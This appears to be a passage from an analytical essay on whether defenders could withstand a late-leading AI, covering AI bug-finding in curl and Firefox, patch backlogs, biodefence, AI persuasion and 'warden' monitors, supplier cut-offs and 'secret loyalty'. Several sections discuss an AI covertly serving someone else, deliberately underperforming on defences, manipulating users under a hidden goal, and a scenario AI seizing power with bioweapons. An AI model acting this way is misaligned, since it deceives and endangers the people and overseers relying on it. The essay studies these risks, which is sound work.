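curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over networks. Its 176,000 lines of code are in more than 20 billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, describes its encounter with Mythos Preview in daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. In the eight to ten months before the scan, his team had used several other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, which led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Perhaps a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. Here, then, a stronger model followed weaker ones that had already done a good deal of work.

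Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code for Stenberg and sent him a report on 6 May 2026. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent several hours on them and decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, nearly all genuine. Stenberg saw no evidence that this set-up found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, and he attributed most of the excitement about the model to marketing. He also noted that new bugs were becoming harder to find as his team fixed the easy ones, which is what the formula predicts as a defender nears saturation.

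In *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen asked Stenberg why Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and one in curl. He said he did not know enough to explain it. The article suggests the reasons may be that Firefox is much larger, that Mozilla may have run many more scans, and that AI tools had already been used to clean up curl's code. The methods also differed, since Mozilla's harness ran test cases, whereas the curl scan checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source code. Curl was also an unusually hard target because professional auditors and automated tools had examined it for years, and its developers had added limits that stop many common programming errors from becoming dangerous.

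Mythos Preview may also not have been much better than its predecessors at finding flaws, a view the security researcher Bruce Schneier takes in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. If he is right, the single flaw found in May does not show that curl was running out of flaws, because nobody had yet searched it with a model much stronger than the earlier ones. The AI Security Institute's tests did find a clear jump in April, but they measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack, which is a different skill from spotting a flaw in code.

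In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects. It uses its strongest models for them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that on 5 November the service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl at once, rating one medium and 44 low, along with 23 ordinary bugs. He does not think Anthropic says which model it used. Of the 34 reports published by 9 November, the curl team had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

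The later scan confirmed six flaws, up from one in May, so curl still had flaws to find then. Some may have entered the code in the intervening six months, and a more thorough scan with the same model might have found the rest. Severity is more informative than the count because a late leader would mostly need serious flaws. Neither scan reported a high-severity flaw in curl, after a year in which several companies' AI tools had examined it. Small flaws kept turning up, but serious ones seem to have become rare.

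This is one small, old and carefully maintained program, though, and the models that examined it were at most a few generations apart. A late acceleration could put the leader's AI many more generations ahead of the AI that defenders had used. AI was still getting better at finding vulnerabilities in November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and reported improved vulnerability discovery (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). That could mean finding the same flaws faster or finding flaws that earlier models could not, and only the second would give a leader a stock of flaws that defenders cannot find.

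### From finding a flaw to closing it

Repairs have come much more slowly than discoveries. A month after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic wrote that software security used to be limited by how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and was now limited by how quickly they could verify, report and repair them. Besides helping its partners, the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

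The AI model first lists a candidate flaw from these scans. An outside security firm usually tries to reproduce it and, if it is real, writes a report for the project's maintainers. In other cases, Anthropic sends the finding straight to the maintainers without that check. The maintainers then have to write and release a fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts the flaws at each stage, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded an early version of it in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

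| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of fixed flaws doubled in five months but remained low. The flaws in May included 530 that Anthropic had reported and estimated to be of high or critical severity. Maintainers had fixed 75 of these, and those fixes took two weeks on average, which suggests that much of the delay comes from waiting for a maintainer's attention. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly.

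VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, gives a lower figure. In November it counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings the company has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated that figure in the trade press. The ledger probably lags behind the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that in September the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Over the next two months the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208. Garrity, who also made VulnCheck's November count, points out that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk.

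Even 12% may overstate the danger of the backlog. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, and curl's experience suggests that maintainers will reject many of these. Others had only just arrived, since the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between September and November. Claude's severity ratings also run high. Among the findings for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. But when outside testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of the free scanner, they judged only one invalid, so most of the backlog in the top categories is probably real.

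Companies that repair their own code can move faster than open-source projects. Anthropic reports that its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributes the difference to open-source projects usually depending on volunteers. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, a survey of some of Anthropic's large partners counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities discovered between April and July, but this figure doesn't show how many were repaired. Holley said that executives at some large technology companies expected to move thousands of engineers onto this work for months.

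Volunteer projects can struggle to keep up with vulnerability reports. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in October that a flood of reports had strained all of curl's key maintainers and that he saw no end to it. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that anyone can help assess them. This saves the maintainers time but lets attackers read about minor flaws before a fix exists. Stenberg thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile because over 90% of reports in recent years have been below high severity.

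A released fix protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's dashboard does not show how many have. Publishing a fix can put everyone else at greater risk because it helps attackers find the flaw, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Some industrial equipment and household devices rarely or never receive updates, so for them this added risk can last for years.

Delay also weakens the one advantage that the formula gives defenders who use the same tools as attackers. Finding the same flaws as the attacker helps the defender only if it closes them before the attacker uses them. If the attacker can turn a flaw into a working attack in an afternoon but the defender needs three months to get a fix installed, finding the flaw at the same time doesn't protect the defender.

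However, the backlog of 2026 should shrink gradually over a long period. Most of these flaws had built up over decades in code that nobody had searched properly, and a maintainer only has to fix each one once. AI can also do more of the checking and repairing, the steps that are holding up the work. Once the backlog is gone, the number of open flaws depends on how quickly new ones arrive and how long each stays open. If a program gains ten new flaws a month, and defenders take three months on average to find each one, repair it and get the repair installed, about 30 are open at any moment. Halving the delay would halve that number. Scanning new code before release, which Mozilla plans to do for every change to Firefox, would also reduce it. A late leader would then face a smaller, constantly changing set of ordinary flaws, plus any that only its own AI could find.

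### Defences that do not depend on finding the flaw

Defenders have some protection even against flaws they cannot see. Several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox in recent years by tampering with shared templates that the privileged part of the browser relied on. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody can alter those templates by default, rather than repairing each case as it came in. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI scans, they found many attempts to use this route, all blocked by the change. This defence did not depend on the model being weaker than Mozilla's own tools.

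Similarly, the curl scan found no memory-safety flaws, which are errors where a program reads or writes memory it should not. The scan's report attributes this partly to curl's strict limits on the size of everything it receives.

Anthropic recommends reducing what an attacker can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study in which Claude examined 25 large open-source projects for features that they exposed unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code before proving who they were, even though the feature was switched off. OpenSSH's developers changed this in the next version. Closing off such code lowers the risk from every unknown flaw inside it, including those that only a much stronger model could find, and defenders don't have to find the flaws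 first.

Barriers that isolate code will not remove every route of attack, because they are software too and can have flaws. One bug that Mozilla published allowed code to escape RLBox, which isolates third-party code within the browser, through a gap in RLBox's own checks. Some routes also have to stay open, since a server must accept connections to be useful.

Holley called it unrealistic to eliminate all working attacks, and said that Mozilla wanted to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. That would be a great success against criminals. But a late leader after a sharp acceleration would be close to that kind of attacker, with perhaps millions of copies of a very capable AI to put to work and a strong reason to use them.

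The internal software of AI companies and armed forces has probably been checked for flaws less thoroughly, since it gets no help from outside volunteers. Its owners may have scanned it thoroughly with good models, but outsiders can't tell. An attacker that steals a copy of the code can take as long as it likes to search it for flaws.

### What the break-ins of 2026 add

AISI's simulated networks had no staff watching them, but Hugging Face, a real technology company, fought back when OpenAI's systems attacked it in July 2026, and the systems still got in. By then, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had had three months to repair widely used software, which was not enough to keep out AI of the gradual phase.

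The case does not establish how a military network or a leading AI laboratory would fare, and a single break-in is far from disabling every rival at once. Attackers also appear to have made little use of the flaws that AI found and reported. By VulnCheck's count, they had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. Prompt repair may partly explain this, as may the ease of older methods, such as using stolen passwords or flaws that companies had left unpatched. A late leader could also use those methods against rivals that had not dealt with them, without using up a zero-day.

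## Institutions, public health and resistance to persuasion

A leader that captured institutions or released a pathogen would be attacking people rather than computers. Defences would include building ventilation, systems that detect outbreaks, and the ability of officials and voters to recognise manipulation. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the fullest argument that AI would strengthen these defences. He was replying to "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025.

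### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

In the scenario's worse ending, the United States races China, and an AI system called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

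In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's superintelligence for the sake of argument, though he expects it to take longer. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

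Buterin's case on pathogens rests on R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if the number falls below 1. He suggests that filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut transmission fourfold. Tests that detect infection within hours, so that people can quarantine, could cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, near the top of his range of 10 to 20. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 usually put at 12 to 18, so a factor of 18 would bring it to 1 or below, but a factor of 10 would not.

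He also expects earlier warning of biological attacks. An ordinary PCR test detects only the genetic sequences it was designed to find, but newer methods can read unfamiliar sequences in environmental samples. If enough places used these methods, they would detect a quietly spreading bioweapon before it reached everyone.

Buterin admits that these measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules), though he thinks neither would give the AI a sudden, clean victory. He also says that a full biological war would be extremely dangerous whatever anyone did. But he argues that if an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already holds a powerful position has a strong reason not to try. Hardening would therefore make decisive action less attractive, and he thinks it comes closer to removing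 the opportunity the longer defenders have to prepare.

The argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities, rather than puppets of the leading AI, must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack every other country's defences at once, and Buterin believes software security will eventually favour defenders. The leading AI must also not control public information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

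To meet the last condition, Buterin wants people to get information from many separate sources and to have a loyal personal AI that runs on their own device. This "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" would help them against a superintelligent persuader. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours on the user's phone. Buterin doubts that everyone would adopt such tools within the few years the scenario allows. He thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and key company staff did, and says many of them already consult several AIs.

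Buterin concludes that it is risky to help one well-meaning company or country win the race, because nobody else would have countermeasures if its AI turned out to be hostile. He would rather slow the most advanced AI, spread weaker AI widely, and protect potential victims instead of watching everyone to catch attackers. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, republished the essay with comments and agreed with much of it, including the danger of a single dominant AI. He disagreed about protecting victims instead of catching attackers, pointing out that societies hunt murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

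### Whether anyone builds the defences in advance

Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion before reading the essay, quoting a general objection he had already posted elsewhere. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead of destructive AI, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, in which delusions seem to grow during long conversations with chatbots. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, let alone invested heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

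The record on biodefence mostly supports him. Buterin describes his biological measures as technologies under development, names no city that has installed them, and accepts that some may be unrealistic to deploy soon. Since 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national programme that tests sewage for viruses, but it mainly looks for known ones. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to design for a new virus. The decision shows that a country can reduce its defences a few years after a pandemic, but it involved one government and one technology, and doesn't settle what other governments would do with much better tools.

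Partial installation would also greatly reduce the combined effect that Buterin gets by multiplying his three measures. If each measure reaches only half of the intended places or people, and the untreated half transmits as before, better air cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The other two factors fall from 3 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 1.2. Together, the three measures cut transmission by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18, and each case of measles would still infect four to six people.

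However, hardening only requires defences to be built before the late acceleration, even if they come after the first harm. A gradual phase of ten years would leave time to respond to several smaller disasters, and slow responses do sometimes arrive. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of smoking, which eventually fell even though governments took decades to act after people widely understood the danger. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that more time would leave more room for defences.

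The leader also has to build things. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, argued that an AI takeover and a broad programme of physical defences would both take years to roll out, so a defender six months behind would be in reasonable shape. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He also distinguished surviving a sudden strike from winning the war that follows. Even if France's power grid resisted superintelligent hacking, France would still have to beat the army of robots and drones the leader had built. Most of his other objections concern who would supply the defences, since in his scenario no rival has a trustworthy AI of similar strength.

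### How persuasive AI already is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, directly compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to win them over, and then rated the position again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000.

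| Persuader | Average shift compared with the neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers limited it. The number of claims was a better predictor of how much people's views shifted than the number of accurate claims, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. In a separate test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save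 the Children by 21 pence per £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A leader that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people, but one that needed only a single vote or signature would not. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger a median of 14 minutes of their attention. A minister with advisers and opponents might be harder to persuade, but the study doesn't test that. It also doesn't test AI beyond the gradual phase, so it gives a lower bound on what a late leader could do.

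### Warnings and guardian AIs

The simplest protection is a warning, and trials disagree about whether it works. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about political issues with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that AI can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the average change of opinion roughly in half and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

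*Just the Facts* (2026) found no such protection when the conversation was about conspiracy theories. People warned that the AI would try to persuade them still reduced their belief by about 9 points, not detectably less than people who were not warned. The warning's failure did no harm here because the AI was arguing against the conspiracy theories. But it suggests that a warning may protect people less against an AI that supplies facts, or apparent facts, than against one that argues about values.

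Flattery is closer to Yudkowsky's example of psychosis. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but it didn't make them less convinced that they had been right or more willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer a false sense of protection. They suggest that a warning affects how people judge the AI, while flattery works by making them feel understood, which the labels didn't change.

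Buterin's proposal goes further than a label, since he wants a second AI to watch the conversation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *LLM Wardens*. They gave 120 people four decisions to make with an AI's help, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. In half of these the AI had a hidden goal, for example to steer the user towards a worse fund that paid the broker a high fee. It succeeded 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% of the time in a group where a "warden" AI read the conversation and privately advised the user when it suspected manipulation. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than the Gemini 3 Flash model that did the manipulating. It protected users least in the hiring task, where the fall was not statistically significant.

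Wachowiak and colleagues then ran simulations in which AI models also played the users, to vary the warden's strength. Manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. These results support Buterin's idea that a somewhat weaker analyser can help a great deal. But the weak wardens came from the same model families as the manipulators and were available at the same time. A late leader's AI could be many generations ahead of the warden and could plan its conversation around the warden's likely objections. In the experiments, the manipulator was trying to influence the user and, as the paper describes its instructions, was not told to defeat the warden.

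The warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to accept good advice from an honest AI, partly because it mistook ordinary discussion of two job candidates for manipulation. An official who has to make many decisions a day may switch off a tool that raises such false alarms.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that detects five manipulative habits in chatbots, including flattery and favouring particular brands. Only one of the tool's four versions significantly reduced how often the 150 participants followed the AI's slanted recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. That version gave a brief warning at the moment of manipulation and required no response. A version that made people write a response did no better. Four out of five participants never reported a manipulative message, even though the warnings changed what some of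 them did. So such a tool can protect people who remain unaware of the manipulation, but those people are unlikely to complain, and a regulator that waits for complaints would learn little.

Yudkowsky was right that nobody built any of these tools before the harms they address appeared, but researchers did begin building them while the AI in question was still weak. The remaining problem is adoption, since the two guardian tools are prototypes that a few hundred people have used, and many firms are slow to take up even ordinary security measures.

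A personal AI adviser is also a target for anyone who wants to influence its user. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when people knew that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. If citizens and ministers come to rely on a guardian AI, whoever controls it will have similar influence over them.

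### How the gradual years could strengthen or weaken institutions

A leader that wants to capture institutions has to get past regulators, courts, auditors, parliaments and newspapers, whose job is to check what powerful people and companies claim. Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a sequence in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, and the use causes an initial harm and then wider damage. They say society can still respond after the capability has spread, by making harmful use harder or riskier (avoidance), stopping it from succeeding (defence), or limiting the damage afterwards (remedy).

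In an election, for example, avoidance might mean making interference a crime and requiring social media users to prove that they are human. Defence might mean marking genuine photographs so people can verify them. In extreme cases, the remedy is to hold the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. The equivalent measures against excessive reliance on AI in government are limits on automation, mandatory human approval of important decisions, and the power to remove an AI that is doing harm.

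Some bodies that check AI models have become stronger. In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues noted that the UK's AI Safety Institute had not received pre-release access to leading models. Two years later the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, was testing the unreleased Mythos Preview. Such a body can contradict a company's account of its own model, but it can only test what the company hands over.

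AI may also help people judge disputes that they could not settle alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged claims about Covid-19 more accurately after two AIs had argued opposite sides than after a single AI adviser had argued one. This was true both of people who trusted the scientific consensus and of people who were sceptical of it. An inquiry could examine a leader's claims this way if it had access to two AIs that were not working together.

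*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that replacing human judges with AI, though faster, would lose the benefit of debate. When AI models acted as judges, debate helped those that started with the right answer and misled those that started with the wrong one, and the two effects cancelled out.

Widely spread AI also strains institutions. It can overload them by making it easy to produce complaints, legal filings, reports and evidence that people then have to read. The flood of vulnerability reports to curl is a small example. In the persuasion experiments, people's views shifted more when they heard more claims, whether or not the claims were true. A committee that receives more material than it can check may therefore be persuaded by it, as well as delayed and tired. Realistic fakes add to the problem, since a politician caught on a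 genuine recording can claim that AI made it.

People may also lose the skills to check things themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that conversations with AI corrected false beliefs but did not make people better at spotting falsehoods on their own. An office that checks everything with AI could be very effective for ten years and then have no staff who can work without it. Bernardi and colleagues describe how this dependence might deepen as organisations rely on AI because it seems more efficient, find that its work has become too complex for people to audit, and turn to AI auditors. Each step may be sensible and even improve decisions on average, while leaving fewer people able to notice if the AI starts serving someone else.

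Hardly anyone measures whether institutions gain or lose overall, so it is hard to say. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes to do so by naming the shocks a society might face, identifying the capacities that should help it cope, and designing measurements for them. A country could use something like this during the gradual phase to find out whether its regulators are keeping up.

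Even strong institutions act at human speed. Bernardi and colleagues describe adapting to AI as a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and seeing whether it works. They say this takes a long time because people in government, industry and the public must first understand the problem, organisations need the money and skill to act, and some responses require countries to agree. If a government needed two years for one round, it could complete five rounds in a ten-year gradual phase but none in a late acceleration that lasted only one year. Rerunning an election takes months, and the leader may not need longer than that.

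Defences that need no further decisions would keep working during the acceleration. A filter cleans the air whatever anyone believes, and a legal requirement that two people approve a military order applies until someone changes the law. Defences that depend on people's judgement are more vulnerable to persuasion. Better air supplies only a factor of 4 of Buterin's 18-fold reduction in transmission, which would leave each case of measles infecting three to five people. The rest depends on people accepting an immune treatment, and on infected people believing a test result and staying at home. A leader with persuasive AI could try to dissuade them from both.

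## Defences that run on the leader's own AI

Most defenders rent their AI. They send code, documents or questions to a model on the supplier's computers and pay for the answers, and that supplier may later become the leader. When Anthropic enlarged its programme for defenders in 2026, it invited roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, all of which would use this one American company's model to find their own weak points. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, most of them provide critical infrastructure.

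If such a supplier became the late leader, its customers would depend on it to protect them from itself. The supplier could cut them off, or the AI could appear to do its job while working for somebody else. Even without bad intent, defenders who use similar models could all miss the same weaknesses.

### Losing access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted defenders. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using them, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

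Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The day before, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its remaining defensive partners, including all those abroad.

The interruption probably did defenders little harm, because Anthropic's older models kept working. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight weaker models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had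 an interest in this result, and the flaws were simple, so it is weak evidence about harder work.

A supplier can also make its AI less useful without ending anyone's access. The safeguards that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and send them to an older model. Some suppliers refuse whole categories of work. Bove reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

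OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, an AI coding tool, began as a commercial decision. SpaceX, which also owns the competing AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would stop supplying models to the tool on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken them. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, eleven weeks, and said that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

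The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and to add its newest ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, notes that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models there anyway by paying OpenAI directly. The companies have not published the financial terms. Clubic reports a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing.

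Both suppliers had commercial reasons to restore access. A leader about to take decisive action would care much less about next year's revenue and would be very unlikely to give eleven weeks' notice. It might also prefer to keep selling until the last moment, because a sudden cut-off would warn everyone that it was about to act.

How much a cut-off would hurt depends on the defence. A model that watches a network for intruders, or a guardian AI that warns an official about manipulation, would stop working at once. Software security would decline more slowly, because flaws that had already been repaired would stay repaired. The program in the earlier example, which usually has about 30 open flaws, would have 60 after three months without repairs. The owner could slow this by freezing changes to the code.

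### AI that works for someone else

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), use the term "secret loyalty" for an AI system that seems to serve its users but covertly advances the interests of one person or small group. Somebody senior at the developer, or an outsider who had broken in, might arrange this. AI that helps to build its successors might also pass the loyalty on to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about people seizing power in their own country, but a supplier's foreign customers would face the same problem. An AI might also have hostile aims that nobody gave it, and to a defender this would look much like a secret loyalty.

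A customer notices a cut-off the same day, whereas a secret loyalty might stay hidden until the leader acts. Discovering a secret loyalty would also cast doubt on work the AI had already done. If a bank learned that the AI maintaining its software was loyal to someone else, it would have to re-examine every repair the AI had made, which could be ten years of work.

Some of the defensive work that the leader's AI does is easy to check. Anyone with a particle counter can measure whether a filter cleans the air, whoever designed it, and another company's model can test a repaired program by attacking it. Advice is much harder to check. If a minister asks an AI which threats to prepare for, the answer may look reasonable for years even if it leaves out the threat that matters. An AI that meant to leave a weakness in the defences would therefore do best to leave it in its advice.

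### Similar models, similar blind spots

A defender who doubts one model can ask a second to check its work. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each model misses 20 of them. If the models' mistakes are independent, together they miss about four. But if ten of the flaws are invisible to every model trained in the usual way, and each model misses another ten of the remaining 90 by chance, two models together miss about 11. Adding more models trained that way would not bring the total below ten.

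Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to expect this in a July 2025 discussion that Kokotajlo hosted of Buterin's reply to "AI 2027". He wrote that even hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies, instead of three to five, would all be using similar methods and data. He did not estimate how far their mistakes would overlap. Anthropic's comparison in June is weak evidence on that overlap, because it found that models from three companies could identify the same simple flaws but did not check which flaws they all missed.

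Shared blind spots do little harm if the attacker has them too, which is why Garfinkel and Dafoe thought correlated discoveries would favour the defender. But after a late acceleration, the leader would have a much stronger model, possibly trained in a new way. Rivals that had all relied on the previous generation would have the same gaps in their defences, so the leader could reuse one discovery against many of them at once.

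### Who would notice if the AI did the work badly

Demski's main objection was that AI would build all of Buterin's filters, sensors and personal advisers, and in "AI 2027" the best AIs are allied with one another. Demski argued that if one of these defences would block a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo added that the first superintelligent systems, if hostile, might merge with their rivals or drive them out of business with better products, leaving nobody else to build the defences.

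Davidson asked whether an AI could hold back this way without being noticed. If people caught it missing insights it could have had, they could train it to stop, and might remove the hostility in the process. Kokotajlo thought the AI would get away with it, and compared it to OpenAI's leaders. He said that if they cared a great deal about preventing concentration of power, they would be developing better ways to govern their company and lobbying to make these compulsory. He believes they are not doing this, but few people find that suspicious because there is no strong consensus that they should. A hostile AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it.

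Davidson then suggested a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for their own 50. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, this is some evidence that the AI is deliberately underperforming, and the company can train against that. He admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, and that it was unclear how much the test would help if it did.

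The test would catch an AI that left out an idea human experts could think of. It would miss an AI that listed every good project but carried one out badly, which is Demski's other worry. The test also depends on the experts still being able to work without the supplier's AI.

Kokotajlo replied that outsiders could run a similar test on OpenAI now by asking independent experts for the best ways to prevent concentration of power. He expected the company to be doing none of the top ten, and complaints about this to change nothing. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Hadshar, said it depended on who was complaining. He said complaints from a few non-profits would have little effect, but those from most of civil society and the US government together would have a substantial one. He thought a company's power over its own AI was closer to the second case.

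Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff wanted the defences and distrusted the AI. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried about competitors, terrorists and China, while only a few junior employees were suspicious of it. Davidson had argued that employees would insist on defences because they don't want to die. Kokotajlo thought the suspicious few would never persuade the rest, because employees could not tell a hostile AI from one that was behaving reasonably, if not quite as they would like.

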